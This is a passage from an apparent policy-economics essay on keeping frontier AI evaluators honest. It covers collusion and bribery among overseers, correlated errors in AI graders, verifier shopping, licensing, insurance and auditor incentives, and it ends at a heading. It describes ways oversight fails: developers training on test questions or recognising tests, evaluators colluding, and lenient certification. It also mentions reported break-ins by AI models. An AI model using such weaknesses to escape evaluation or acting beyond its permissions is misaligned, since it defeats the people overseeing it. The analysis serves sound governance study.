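In the race between two overseers, a reward above 25 was enough because either one could collect it by reporting while the other stayed silent. But if neither can report without the other's consent, the pair gives up only one reward between them by hiding the evidence. With a reward of 30, silencing the pair costs the developer 60, compared with 120 for two rivals. The reward must therefore exceed 50 again, as it did for a single overseer. Adding more overseers does not strengthen the deterrence if they join the pact, but the public still pays for the extra tests.

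### What could bind overseers to each other

One reason for the overseers to keep such a pact is that they will work together again. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each overseer gained 25 if both stayed silent and 30 if it alone reported, so betrayal brought an extra 5. Suppose the same two overseers examine one AI model after another, both find damaging evidence in a tenth of evaluations, and neither trusts the other again after a betrayal. The pact is then worth 2.5 to each of them per future evaluation. If they value each evaluation at 90% of the one before, the pact's future value to each is 22.5, far more than the 5 gained by breaking it. To make betrayal worthwhile, the principal would have to raise the bonus from 30 to more than 47.5. With the bonus at 30, the pact fails only if they value the next evaluation at less than two thirds of the present one, perhaps because they are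 unlikely to work together again.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that make cartels stable. Collusion is easier when a few actors deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish cheats, and when newcomers find it hard to enter. Frontier AI evaluation meets some of these conditions. Few groups have the expertise, and a published report would immediately show who had broken an agreement. But many honest professions also meet some of these conditions, which only make collusion feasible.

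A common funder could punish a breach even if the overseers never worked together again. If one foundation funds both overseers and values good relations with developers, each may expect to lose its grant for embarrassing the other. A funder that wants damaging evidence published would have the opposite effect, so the funder's aims matter more than whether the overseers share it. A shared labour market is a weaker tie, but staff who expect to move between evaluation groups may hesitate to expose a group they'd like to join.

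Evaluators who all want to keep their access to a developer's AI model can stay silent without a pact. Paying two rivals for their silence is expensive because money spent on one isn't available for the other, but a developer can give a second evaluator access without taking anything from the first. Suppose continued access is worth 40 to each evaluator, costs the developer almost nothing, and ends for anyone who reports damaging evidence. A reward of 30 for reporting is then too small, whether there are one, two or ten evaluators. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have little bargaining power because they work under voluntary agreements and a developer that dislikes their terms can walk away.

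### Comparing reports to catch a lie

Overlapping knowledge can also help the principal. Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, studied auctions in which the bidders know things about each other that the seller doesn't. They worked out when the seller can use this knowledge to earn as much, on average, as if he knew what every bidder was willing to pay. The seller makes each bidder's payment depend on what the others report, so that a bidder who lies should expect to lose by it.

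The same device works on overseers. Suppose two overseers each conclude that an AI model is "dangerous" or "clear", both conclusions are equally likely, and their honest conclusions match 80% of the time. The principal pays each overseer 20 when their reports match and fines each 80 when they differ. An honest overseer breaks even on average. An overseer who lies while the other is honest matches only 20% of the time and loses 60 on average, while the developer's bribe is worth at most 50. This deters the bribe at no average cost to the principal, even though nobody can verify the overseers' conclusions.

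In theory any overlap is enough, but the bets must grow as the overlap shrinks. If honest conclusions match only 55% of the time, the principal has to pay 270 for a match and charge 330 for a mismatch to get the same effect, and few evaluators could pay that penalty. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof that the auction result fails when bidders cannot bear large losses or dislike risk. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, showed that the result also depends on a technical assumption about which beliefs the designer considers possible. The bets sort people by what they expect others to report, so they can't separate two people who expect the same reports but want different things.

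### How collusion blunts the comparison

A more basic problem is that both overseers can always report "clear". Their reports then always match, and each collects 20 per evaluation without running any tests. They can also sell their silence to the developer.

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, studied how well comparing reports works when the people reporting can coordinate. In their model, two users of a public good tell the government how much they value it, and the government decides how much to provide and how to tax them. The users can agree on what to say and compensate each other. If they know each other's true valuations, a scheme is collusion-proof only if truthful reports leave them at least as well off in total as any other pair of reports. In the overseer example, the bribe is worth 50 to the pair, so two reports of "dangerous"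 must bring them at least 50 more than two reports of "clear", the same threshold as for the silent pact.

The table applies their results to overseers. The match is only approximate because the users in the model report on themselves rather than on a third party.

| Overlap in what the two know | If they act separately | If they collude |
|---|---|---|
| None | Comparing reports is useless, and honesty costs the principal money | The same, as collusion adds no cost |
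| Slight | Honesty is free, but only with huge bets | Honesty costs money, and decisions get worse |
| Nearly complete, each keeps its findings private | Honesty is free, with modest bets | Almost as good as without collusion |
| Nearly complete, colluders share their findings | Honesty is free, with modest bets | The principal has to ignore much of what they report |

When the two parties' information overlaps only slightly, the principal needs large rewards and penalties, and a colluding pair can choose its reports to collect the rewards and avoid the penalties. When they know nearly the same things, honest parties almost never disagree, so the principal loses little by responding drastically to disagreement. In Laffont and Martimort's model, the government cancels the project whenever the reports differ. Colluders who can't verify each other's information struggle to make their reports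 match, because each has reasons to mislead the other about what it knows. They no longer have this problem once they can show each other their information.

The model assumes that side contracts always hold, as a stand-in for repeated dealings. This is the best case for the colluders, so real overseers may do less damage than the last column suggests. But AI evaluators can easily show each other their findings by sending a log file.

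### Making the same mistake

Two overseers can also fail together without any deal. If each misses a real danger with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss it with probability m² + ρm(1 − m). When m is 0.3, this is 0.09 if the misses are independent and 0.195 if the correlation is 0.5. If the overseers run the same test and always fail together, it is 0.3, and the second overseer catches nothing the first one misses.

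| Correlation between misses | Both miss the danger | At least one finds it | Share of these findings that both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 91% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 80.5% | 74% |
| 1 | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The last two columns show a tradeoff. Overseers catch dangers more easily when they fail in different ways, but the race to report deters bribery only when both have the evidence, so no single degree of overlap is best for both purposes.

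Correlation also changes whether a second round of tests is worth its cost. In the earlier example, where each overseer missed half of all dangers, the second round prevented 10 units of harm per evaluation if the misses were independent. At a correlation of 0.5, it prevents only 5, so a second round costing 6 units would cost more than the harm it prevents through detection.

One source of shared error is the use of AI models to grade other AI models, which is much cheaper than paying experts to grade thousands of answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether such graders favour models that resemble them. Raw agreement is a poor measure of resemblance because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond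 chance as a share of the maximum possible beyond chance, counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models graded 39 others on 8,707 exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the grader. The grader then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. The correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the grader averaged 0.84. Some of this arose because better models should get higher marks and also resemble good graders, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the small Qwen model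 scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They tested 2024 models on exam questions, so the size of the effect in today's safety evaluations is unknown. Still, two evaluators who use the same grader, or graders that resemble the developer's model, could both honestly publish reports that are too mild. Rewarding evaluators for reporting bad news wouldn't fix this, but using a different grader or adding a human check might.

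### Leaving the work to the other overseer

Overseers who care about safety may still search less when they know someone else is searching. Suppose catching a dangerous AI model is worth 60 to each evaluator, whoever catches it, and a thorough search costs 5. Suppose also that a fifth of models are dangerous and a thorough search catches half of them. An evaluator working alone expects to gain 6 from searching, which is more than the cost, so it searches. If a second evaluator is already searching, the first expects to gain only 3, which is less than the cost, because the second would catch half of the same dangerous models anyway.

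At best, one of the pair will then search while the other does nothing. They may do worse if neither can see what the other is doing. In one stable outcome, each searches a third of the time and together they catch only 31% of dangerous models, compared with 50% for a lone evaluator who knows that nobody else is looking. Naming one evaluator as responsible for each test would remove the confusion over who should search. Paying each evaluator for its own logged work would get both to search.

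Separate regulators can also interfere with each other through what economists call common agency, in which one party answers to several principals who set their terms separately. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, modelled a firm that answers to two regulators, one of whom moves first. The two regulators leave the firm less profit from its private information than a single regulator would, but they also make production less efficient. A firm would pay to protect that profit, so reducing it may even reduce the temptation to bribe.

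Martimort then dropped the assumption that regulators keep their word. A regulator that has threatened to delay a release after a bad finding may be tempted to settle for something easier when it gets one. Separating regulators makes such renegotiation harder, which turns a disadvantage of separation into an advantage. For AI, this advantage would presumably disappear if the two regulators shared enough interests to settle together.

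### Who monitors the monitors

A second overseer can expose the first only if it has a reason to work honestly. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, illustrates the problem with a doping test. An athlete gives two blood samples, and a second laboratory tests sample B if the first finds drugs in sample A. No blood remains after that, so nobody can contradict the second laboratory. If it gains from a conviction, it will report drugs regardless of the blood, and if it gains nothing either way, it won't pay for the test. The first laboratory knows that the second report won't depend on the blood, so it has no reason to test honestly either.

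Even a thousand samples wouldn't solve this. Nobody checks the last laboratory's work, so it has no reason to test honestly. The laboratory before it therefore has no honest check on its own work, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Strulovici proves that no system of rewards and penalties avoids this if the laboratories act one after another, testing costs something, none of them cares about the truth, and the supply of evidence has a fixed limit. When the evidence is reproducible, the principal can induce honest work by rewarding each laboratory whose report later findings confirm.

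If a developer keeps a copy of an AI model, any number of evaluators can run the same test on it. But they can no longer get the same evidence if the developer deletes that version, ends access or trains a later model on the test questions. An investigation of a past incident is more like the blood sample, because there may be only one copy of the logs.

The result also depends on everyone believing that everyone else is purely selfish. If the first laboratory believes that the second will probably test honestly, the principal can hold the first to account for any discrepancy, and the first will test honestly too. One trusted overseer can therefore discipline less scrupulous ones. Another remedy, which Strulovici takes from a 2012 paper by the economist David Rahman, is for the principal to arrange violations and see whether the monitor catches them. For AI, this would mean sending an evaluator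 a model with a planted flaw. It wouldn't work if the developer could tell the evaluator which model had the flaw.

Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, ask how to arrange monitors so that honest work doesn't depend on trust of this kind. Their agents do related tasks, and each one who works hard learns something that helps to check the others. Having two agents check each other is cheap, but each then has a reason to work only if she expects the other to, so both might shirk. The cheapest arrangement that rules this out is a chain. The principal checks the agent whose task is closest to the principal's own expertise, then uses that agent's report to check the next, and so on, and nobody's pay depends on the report of someone further down.

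The cost of each link depends on how closely related the two tasks are. Suppose the work costs an agent 5, and she could instead guess and match her checker's report half the time. If honest work would match 90% of the time, a bonus of 12.5 for a match is enough to make the work worthwhile. If the tasks differ so much that honest work would match only 60% of the time, the bonus has to be 50. The principal therefore tends to keep the agents on familiar tasks. This is a serious drawback if novel AI dangers are very different from anything a government can check for itself.

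Ichihashi and colleagues show that secret random assignment reduces the problem. Most agents work on widely spread tasks, but each knows there is a small chance that a colleague has a nearly identical task, with a large bonus if their reports agree. The paper is about laziness. Bribery would be harder for the chain of overseers to withstand, because a developer that bribed the first one would corrupt the standard by which the principal judges all the rest.

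### Secrets from the developer

Most of these schemes fail if the developer can watch the overseers at work. Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that most proposals for secure evaluation protect only the developer. An evaluator needs to hide its test questions, because a developer could train its next AI model on them. The evaluator may also need to hide its methods. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from cues such as steering-wheel position and air pressure, and cut pollution only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect tests this way, since it usually knows when one is taking place.

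Evaluators mostly reach a proprietary AI model through the developer's own servers, where the developer could record everything. Some developers promise certain customers not to store any data. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether this promise covers outside evaluations or how anyone could verify it.

Keeping the evaluator's findings private also reduces what the developer will pay for silence. In the running example, the developer knows that its AI model is dangerous. If it can also see that the evaluator found the evidence, silence is worth 100 to it. If it can't, it has to pay for every mild report about a dangerous model, and half of those would have been mild anyway, so it will pay at most 50 per report. That payment is worth 25 to the evaluator, so a reward for reporting the evidence deters collusion if it is above 25, rather than above 50. But a corrupt evaluator can undo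 this by showing the developer what it found and asking for a bribe. Privacy therefore works better against tacit rewards than against explicit bribes.

There are reasonable objections to keeping evaluation methods private. Outsiders need to judge whether an evaluation was any good, and a developer may know best how to test its own model. After an early evaluation by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped more if it had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that privacy may mean evaluators have to rediscover things the developer already knows, but think the independence may be worth it. They suggest that official accreditation could vouch for quality without exposing the tests. They also discuss a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, though somebody would then have to monitor the intermediary.

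### Which kinds of sharing help

A defender of using several overseers can accept most of this and reply that the damage depends on what the overseers share and when. The principal can still compare their reports if each overseer submits its findings before learning what the others found. Overseers who compare notes first are in the situation described in the last row of the table on collusion. Publishing all the findings and disagreements after the reports are submitted avoids this harm and lets evaluators learn from each other's mistakes. Sharing test methods is harder to judge, because it can improve a weak evaluator's work but also make all the evaluators miss the same things.

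Cartel enforcement offers some ways to break a pact. Auctioneers often prefer sealed bids because a cartel member can then undercut its partners without being caught immediately. Confidential reports would give overseers similar cover, but if there are only two, the betrayed partner would know who had talked. The information must also have another possible source, such as a regulator that repeats some tests at random. Authorities also offer leniency to the first conspirator who confesses. As Idowu and colleagues recount, the truck maker MAN escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros in 2016 by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. Offering overseers the same leniency would give each reason to fear that the other will confess first.

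Rotating the overseers could also help. In the repeated example, the pact fails at a bonus of 30 if the same two overseers have less than a two-thirds chance of meeting in the next evaluation. Four groups form six possible pairs, so a random draw repeats a pair only one time in six. But in a field this small, a group that exposed its partner might lose the other groups' trust too, and rotation would then achieve little.

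Common incentives are harmless when overseers share a wish to publish bad news. If even one overseer counts betraying its mission as a loss of 60, it will refuse a bribe worth 50, and any pact that needs its consent will fail. The defenders' case is weakest where every overseer wants access from the same developer, because neither sealed reports nor rotation changes what each would lose by reporting. A contract that guaranteed access for two years, whatever the evaluator found, would remove the loss of 40 and let a reward of 30 work again, at least until the contract came up for renewal.

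## Two views on verifiers that developers choose and pay

Even if a contract guarantees an evaluator access for two years, someone must then decide whether to renew it. In the leading proposals for licensed verifiers, the developer makes that decision and also pays the fees. Supporters expect a state licence to keep verifiers honest anyway, while critics expect verifiers to win business by going easy on developers.

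### Private verifiers under a state licence

The idea of "regulatory markets" comes from Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to buy verifiers' services. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal like "no help with biological weapons" into tests, and can't revise rules as fast as the technology changes. It argues that industry has the skill but doesn't answer to voters, who should have a say in how much risk to accept. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that governments set the outcomes and private verifiers work out how to achieve them.

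They describe how this might work for biological weapons:

1. The government announces a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed verifier.
2. A public expert group licenses verifiers whose testing justifies high confidence that a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins.
3. Developers compare the licensed verifiers on cost and efficiency, hire one, and may switch later.
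4. The expert group keeps checking the verifiers' methods and results, and can suspend, restrict or revoke a licence.

Hadfield and Clark argue that developers who are free to switch verifiers could not pick a mild one, because the licence fixes the quality that each verifier must deliver. Verifiers could win clients only by testing faster or more cheaply. Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract investors, and engineers who now work for AI companies, to build tools that a public agency would never build. Verifiers would also have a reason to expose rivals that won clients by cheating.

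The policy analyst Dean Ball would make the scheme voluntary. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he objects to leaving AI safety standards to the courts because so few lawsuits reach trial that judges set little precedent, and because juries award very different sums for similar harms. He also compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't pay for frauds that callers commit. Under his alternative, as summarised in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a developer that meets the standards of a licensed private body would be safe from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

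The non-profit Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom's certificate would protect developers less than Ball's version would. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* describes the certificate as a rebuttable presumption, meaning a court would assume that a certified developer had taken heightened care unless the victim proved otherwise. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program for such verifiers, and a bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire them.

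Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for that bill in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom. He and Hadfield point out that the public knows about the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the companies chose to disclose them. They think METR, Apollo Research and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise and lack only a system that requires and rewards its use.

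### How much a verifier fears losing its licence

The threat of revocation works better on a verifier with many clients. Suppose each client is worth the same, and a client who gets a damaging report moves to a rival. A verifier with five clients loses one by reporting honestly. If it certifies a dangerous model, it keeps all five unless the government finds out and revokes its licence, in which case it loses all five. So honesty pays if the chance of being caught is more than one in five. With ten clients, the chance need only be more than one in ten. The threat is useless against a verifier with a single client, since an honest report would cost it as much as losing its licence.

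Frontier AI has few developers. If three verifiers share six developers equally, the government has to catch more than half of all lenient certificates to deter them. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that an industry of two or three companies could hardly support competing verifiers. They suggest limiting each verifier's market share to preserve competition, but this would also leave each verifier with less business to lose if its licence is revoked. They also expect governments to save effort by overseeing five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies, but there would be no such saving with only six companies. Fines on top of revocation would help, as would a licence that also covered work in other industries.

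The government also needs some way to tell a good verifier from a lax one. In Hadfield and Clark's example of self-driving cars, it can compare verifiers' records because cars have enough accidents. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a developer with a good verifier has a serious incident once in 20 years on average, and one with a lax verifier once in 10. After five years with two clients each, the lax verifier has a 37% chance of a spotless record, compared with 61% for the good one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is good, and the expert group would have to judge the verifier's methods directly. This is soft information, and the experts would need to know nearly as much as the verifiers do to assess it.

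Ball's liability shield makes collusion harder to prevent, because a certificate that also protects against lawsuits is worth more to the developer. If the shield saves the developer in the running example 40 in expected damages, hiding the evidence is worth 140 instead of 100, and the overseer's reward for reporting it has to exceed 70 instead of 50. A law could offset this by cancelling the shield of every developer that a disgraced verifier had certified, which would give developers a reason to avoid the laxest verifier.

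### The credit-rating precedent

Critics of having developers pay their verifiers usually cite the credit rating agencies, which grade how likely bonds are to be repaid. Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that a bank that met a reluctant analyst at one agency took its business to a more compliant one. Scholl thinks it would have made no sense for the agencies to behave differently. They would have lost market share at once by being strict, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. A firm that values next year's money at 90% of this year's would treat a certain penalty in ten years like a 35% chance of the same penalty today.

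Hadfield and Clark draw a different lesson from the same disaster. They stress that the rating agencies had legal protection against claims over mistaken ratings, and that no government body formally oversaw their work. On this reading, 2008 shows what happens when private verifiers have no regulator above them, whereas Hadfield and Clark propose verifiers that do. Scholl replies in effect that the agencies did have government certification, so a licence alone gives little assurance.

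These readings are compatible. Verifiers that developers choose and pay are tempted to favor them, and oversight determines whether they do. The disagreement is over whether governments would ever punish a verifier severely enough to deter this. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. There would probably be even fewer verifiers of frontier AI.

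The standard economic model of the problem gives the critics some support. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. In this market, competition between agencies can reduce efficiency. An earlier version (2009) compares one agency with two that follow the same rating policy, and finds that investors are worse off with two because the issuer can shop between them. The model also predicts that agencies understate risk more in booms than in recessions. If the same holds for AI, verifiers will be most lenient while the industry is growing fast.

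### Shopping among honest verifiers

A developer can get a misleading certificate even if nobody colludes. Suppose that three honest verifiers each wrongly pass an unsafe model with probability 0.2, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer that needs only one certificate can try them in turn until one passes the model. All three reject it with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the developer gets its certificate with probability 0.488. If the developer needs all three to pass the model, the probability falls to 0.2³ = 0.008.

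The table adds two more assumptions, that each verifier wrongly fails 10% of safe models and that a fifth of all models are unsafe.

| Rule for certification | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that fail | Share of certified models that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier, fixed in advance | 20% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
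| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 0.3% |

Adding verifiers therefore makes certification much safer or much less safe, depending on which reports count. Requiring two passes out of three produces fewer errors of both kinds than using a single verifier, though it costs three times as much. If any one pass is enough, about 11% of certified models are unsafe, and a model that passed only after two failures has a 78% chance of being unsafe. Someone who sees the certificate and assumes that the developer asked only one verifier will estimate the chance that the model is unsafe at about 5%. The trusting investors in Bolton and colleagues' model make the same kind of mistake.

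In 2009, the economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp built a theory in which this kind of shopping inflates ratings, especially of complex assets. Honest raters disagree more about things that are hard to judge, which gives the issuer more ratings to choose from. AI models are hard to judge too, so honest verifiers may disagree about them a lot. If the three verifiers instead always made the same mistakes, shopping would be pointless, and 20% of unsafe models would pass under every rule in the table.

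Bolton and colleagues suggest that issuers should pay rating agencies before seeing the rating, and that every rating should become public. Paying in advance gives a verifier less reason to soften its verdict, but the developer could still hide a bad one unless publication is required. Publication alone isn't enough either, because a verifier whose fee depended on an acceptable verdict would still soften it. Even together, the two measures don't stop a developer from hiring a different verifier next year, or from asking around beforehand about which one has the easiest tests.

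### Taking the choice away from developers

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, rotate assessors between companies and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

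With such a fund, an assessor who reports bad news no longer loses the developer's fees, and the developer can't pick a lenient assessor. But the developer still controls access and future jobs, and Koivula and Tlaie list later jobs and shares in AI companies among the threats to independence. They also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should provide the fund's first money. If contributions stay voluntary, companies that dislike the reports can stop paying, so assessors who all depend on the fund have a reason not to upset those companies. A compulsory levy would remove most of this danger.

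Assigning verifiers by lottery also ends shopping, even if the developer still pays. This moves the developer from the second row of the table to the first, where 20% of unsafe models pass instead of 48.8%. The verifier's chance of further work no longer depends on its verdict. Researchers have tested a version of this lottery on pollution auditors in India.

Scholl objects that a lottery "destroys the competitive incentives" that supporters of licensing count on to improve methods. A verifier that can't win clients by improving its tests has little reason to improve them. The government could give better verifiers more places in the draw, but then it would have to measure their quality. Hadfield and Clark already assume in their scheme that it can, so they can hardly object to that requirement. A lottery among three verifiers also leaves developers free to reward a mild report with a job.

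Fathom itself takes the conflict of interest seriously. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says there will always be a perception of lost impartiality "when it's a pay-for-play business". He proposes that accreditors oversee the auditors and check that everyone follows the same rules. An accreditor can enforce minimum standards, but the developer can still choose the most lenient verifier that meets them.

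### Making insurers carry the loss

The *AI Frontiers* essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake. Suppose an unsafe model has a 1% chance each year of causing 2,000 in damage, and a safe one has a 0.1% chance. The average yearly damage is then 20 for the unsafe model and 2 for the safe one. An insurer that mistakes the unsafe model for a safe one and charges 2 to cover it loses 18 a year on average, whereas a verifier that makes the same mistake loses nothing unless the government notices.

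Developers would still shop around, but for the lowest premium. The lowest quote tends to come from the insurer that has underestimated the risk most. Because that insurer pays for its mistake, insurers have a reason to examine the risk closely before they bid low. LawAI adds that an insurer may care about safety more than its clients do. For example, a company that insures every house on a street saves money when fireproofing one house also protects the neighbours, while the homeowner who did the fireproofing gains nothing from that extra protection.

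Insurance is weakest against the largest disasters. If the insurer in the example has only 500 to lose, its average loss is 5 on the unsafe model and 0.5 on the safe one, and the gap between them shrinks from 18 to 4.5. Trout (2024) notes that governments have stepped in as insurers of last resort for such risks, including terrorism and nuclear accidents. Public cover makes insurance possible, but taxpayers then bear the part of the loss that most needs monitoring. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and stand to lose it if a defined disaster happens. This would put more private money at risk, but only for disasters defined in advance.

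Insurers may also be unable or unwilling to do the job. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which AI models their clients run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG and two other insurers have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Ball recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty over liability left American makers of vaccines and aircraft struggling to find affordable insurance, or any at all.

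Freedman and Hadfield see independent verification as the missing condition for an insurance market, since insurers now have no trusted outside assessment. Verification and insurance fit together best if the insurer hires the verifier, because the insurer would lose money if the report understated the risk, at least up to the policy limit.

### Paying auditors who find faults

In most of the collusion models, the principal rewards an overseer for reporting bad news. Bova and colleagues (2024) warn in *Both eyes open* that such rewards can destroy the market for auditing. Their model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies, and a government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tests. Investing costs an auditor 1 more than it earns from companies, but lets it catch 60% of the unsafe companies. An auditor that doesn't invest breaks even and catches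 none. Each company then sees whether its auditor invested and decides how much care to take.

Suppose companies develop safely only when they face a good auditor. The government can offer auditors a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, or it can pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour.

| | Auditor invests in good tests | Auditor doesn't invest |
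|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Develop safely | Cut corners |
| Auditor's profit with the bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Auditor's profit with the refundable payment | 0.2 | 0 |

If auditors earn a bounty only for catching offenders, a good auditor never collects it, because its clients behave well. Auditors then stop investing, and companies cut corners. A larger bounty doesn't help as long as companies behave well under good auditors. Bova and colleagues call such rewards "Adversarial Incentives" and warn that a reputation system which favours auditors for catching offenders can have the same effect. Their alternative, "Vigilant Incentives", pays auditors for deterrence whether or not they find anything.

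The reward in the running example has the same problem. The example assumed that a fifth of models are dangerous whatever the overseer does. When a search took 5 units of effort, a reward above 100 was enough to make the overseer search and report. If good oversight leads developers to make only one model in 50 dangerous, the reward has to exceed 550, because the overseer rarely finds anything. Planted flaws would help, since they give a careful overseer something to find even when developers behave well.

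Bova and colleagues simulate auditors and companies that copy their most successful peers. The refundable payment leads many auditors to invest, but not all, because some become complacent once companies behave well, and the unsafe behaviour then returns. The benefit is smaller with ten AI companies than with 50, which is bad news for frontier AI. The researchers also find that private auditors are less likely than a government regulator to slow companies down when the risks are low, because auditors stop investing where they can't deter anyone. This advantage matters much less when AI can do large harm to outsiders, as the most capable models might.

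With a refundable payment, a good auditor who honestly misses a fault also loses the money, and good auditors in the model miss 40% of unsafe companies. The researchers acknowledge that few firms may want a business in which one missed fault could ruin them. The model also leaves out side contracts, through which a company could still offer an auditor more than 1.2 to overlook a fault.

Above all, the government has to monitor AI companies itself to find the faults that verifiers miss. The threat to revoke licences, which Hadfield and Clark propose, also depends on finding these faults. Public incidents would reveal the most serious ones too late. The government could find some of them before release by repeating a random sample of the tests, but it would need skilled testers whom no developer had chosen.

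## Do more overseers report more strictly? Evidence from bond ratings, vehicle tests and banks

A second overseer might expose what the first one hides, or might give the developer a more lenient one to hire. AI evaluation is probably too new and too small for anyone to measure which effect is stronger. Economists have measured this for company bonds, car emissions tests and American banks, where several overseers judge the same kind of thing by the same standard.

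Rating agencies and car testers compete for business from the people they examine, who can go elsewhere. State and federal bank supervisors, by contrast, have separate legal mandates, and a bank can't dismiss either of them for being strict.

### A third agency in the bond market

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the rating of American company bonds until Fitch, a smaller rival, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences between industries to test whether S&P and Moody's rated differently where Fitch was a stronger rival.

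Their ratings were higher where Fitch had a larger share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. The figure was about one in nine when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, and one in 17 for individual bonds. The effect was larger for firms with heavy debts, which gain most from a good rating.

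The ratings also became less informative. Investors normally accept a lower return on a highly rated bond, but this link between ratings and returns was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high than where it was low. Ratings predicted defaults less well too. The table compares firms rated investment grade with firms rated below it (junk). The ratios in the last row are Becker and Milbourn's, and the approximate default rates above them are calculated from the paper's coefficients.

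| In default three years later | Fitch's share 13% | Fitch's share 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Junk firms | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Investment-grade firms | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Ratio | 7.7 | 2.2 |

The fall from 7.7 to 2.2 is weaker evidence of inflated ratings than it looks. Inflation would move the strongest junk firms up to investment grade, which should raise the default rate among the weaker firms left behind. Instead, the junk default rate fell by more than half. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the year, so Fitch's share may simply have been high when few firms were defaulting. With adjustments for year, industry and the firms' accounts, the predictive power of ratings still fell by almost two thirds. But the sample contains fewer than 200 defaults, and the result was only weakly significant in the most demanding version of the test.

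Rating shopping can't easily explain these results, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every American company bond whether or not the issuer pays. A company could add a Fitch rating but couldn't remove the other two. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition left the older agencies with less future profit to protect. For example, suppose leniency earns an agency 30 now but carries a 50% chance of losing all its later business. If that business is worth 100, the expected loss is 50 and the agency stays strict. If a new rival reduces the value of that business to 50, the expected loss is only 25, so the agency gains more by being lenient. The researchers don't claim that the agencies set out to deceive investors, so this is evidence of leniency but not of hidden deals.

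The main weakness of this evidence is that Fitch chose where to expand. Becker and Milbourn checked the obvious alternative explanations. Fitch's share didn't follow growth in debt or in profits. Company accounts predicted defaults equally well where Fitch was strong and where it was weak, so it hadn't simply entered industries that were hard to judge. The finding on rating levels is still disputed, because later researchers who controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings.

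### Car testers with rivals nearby
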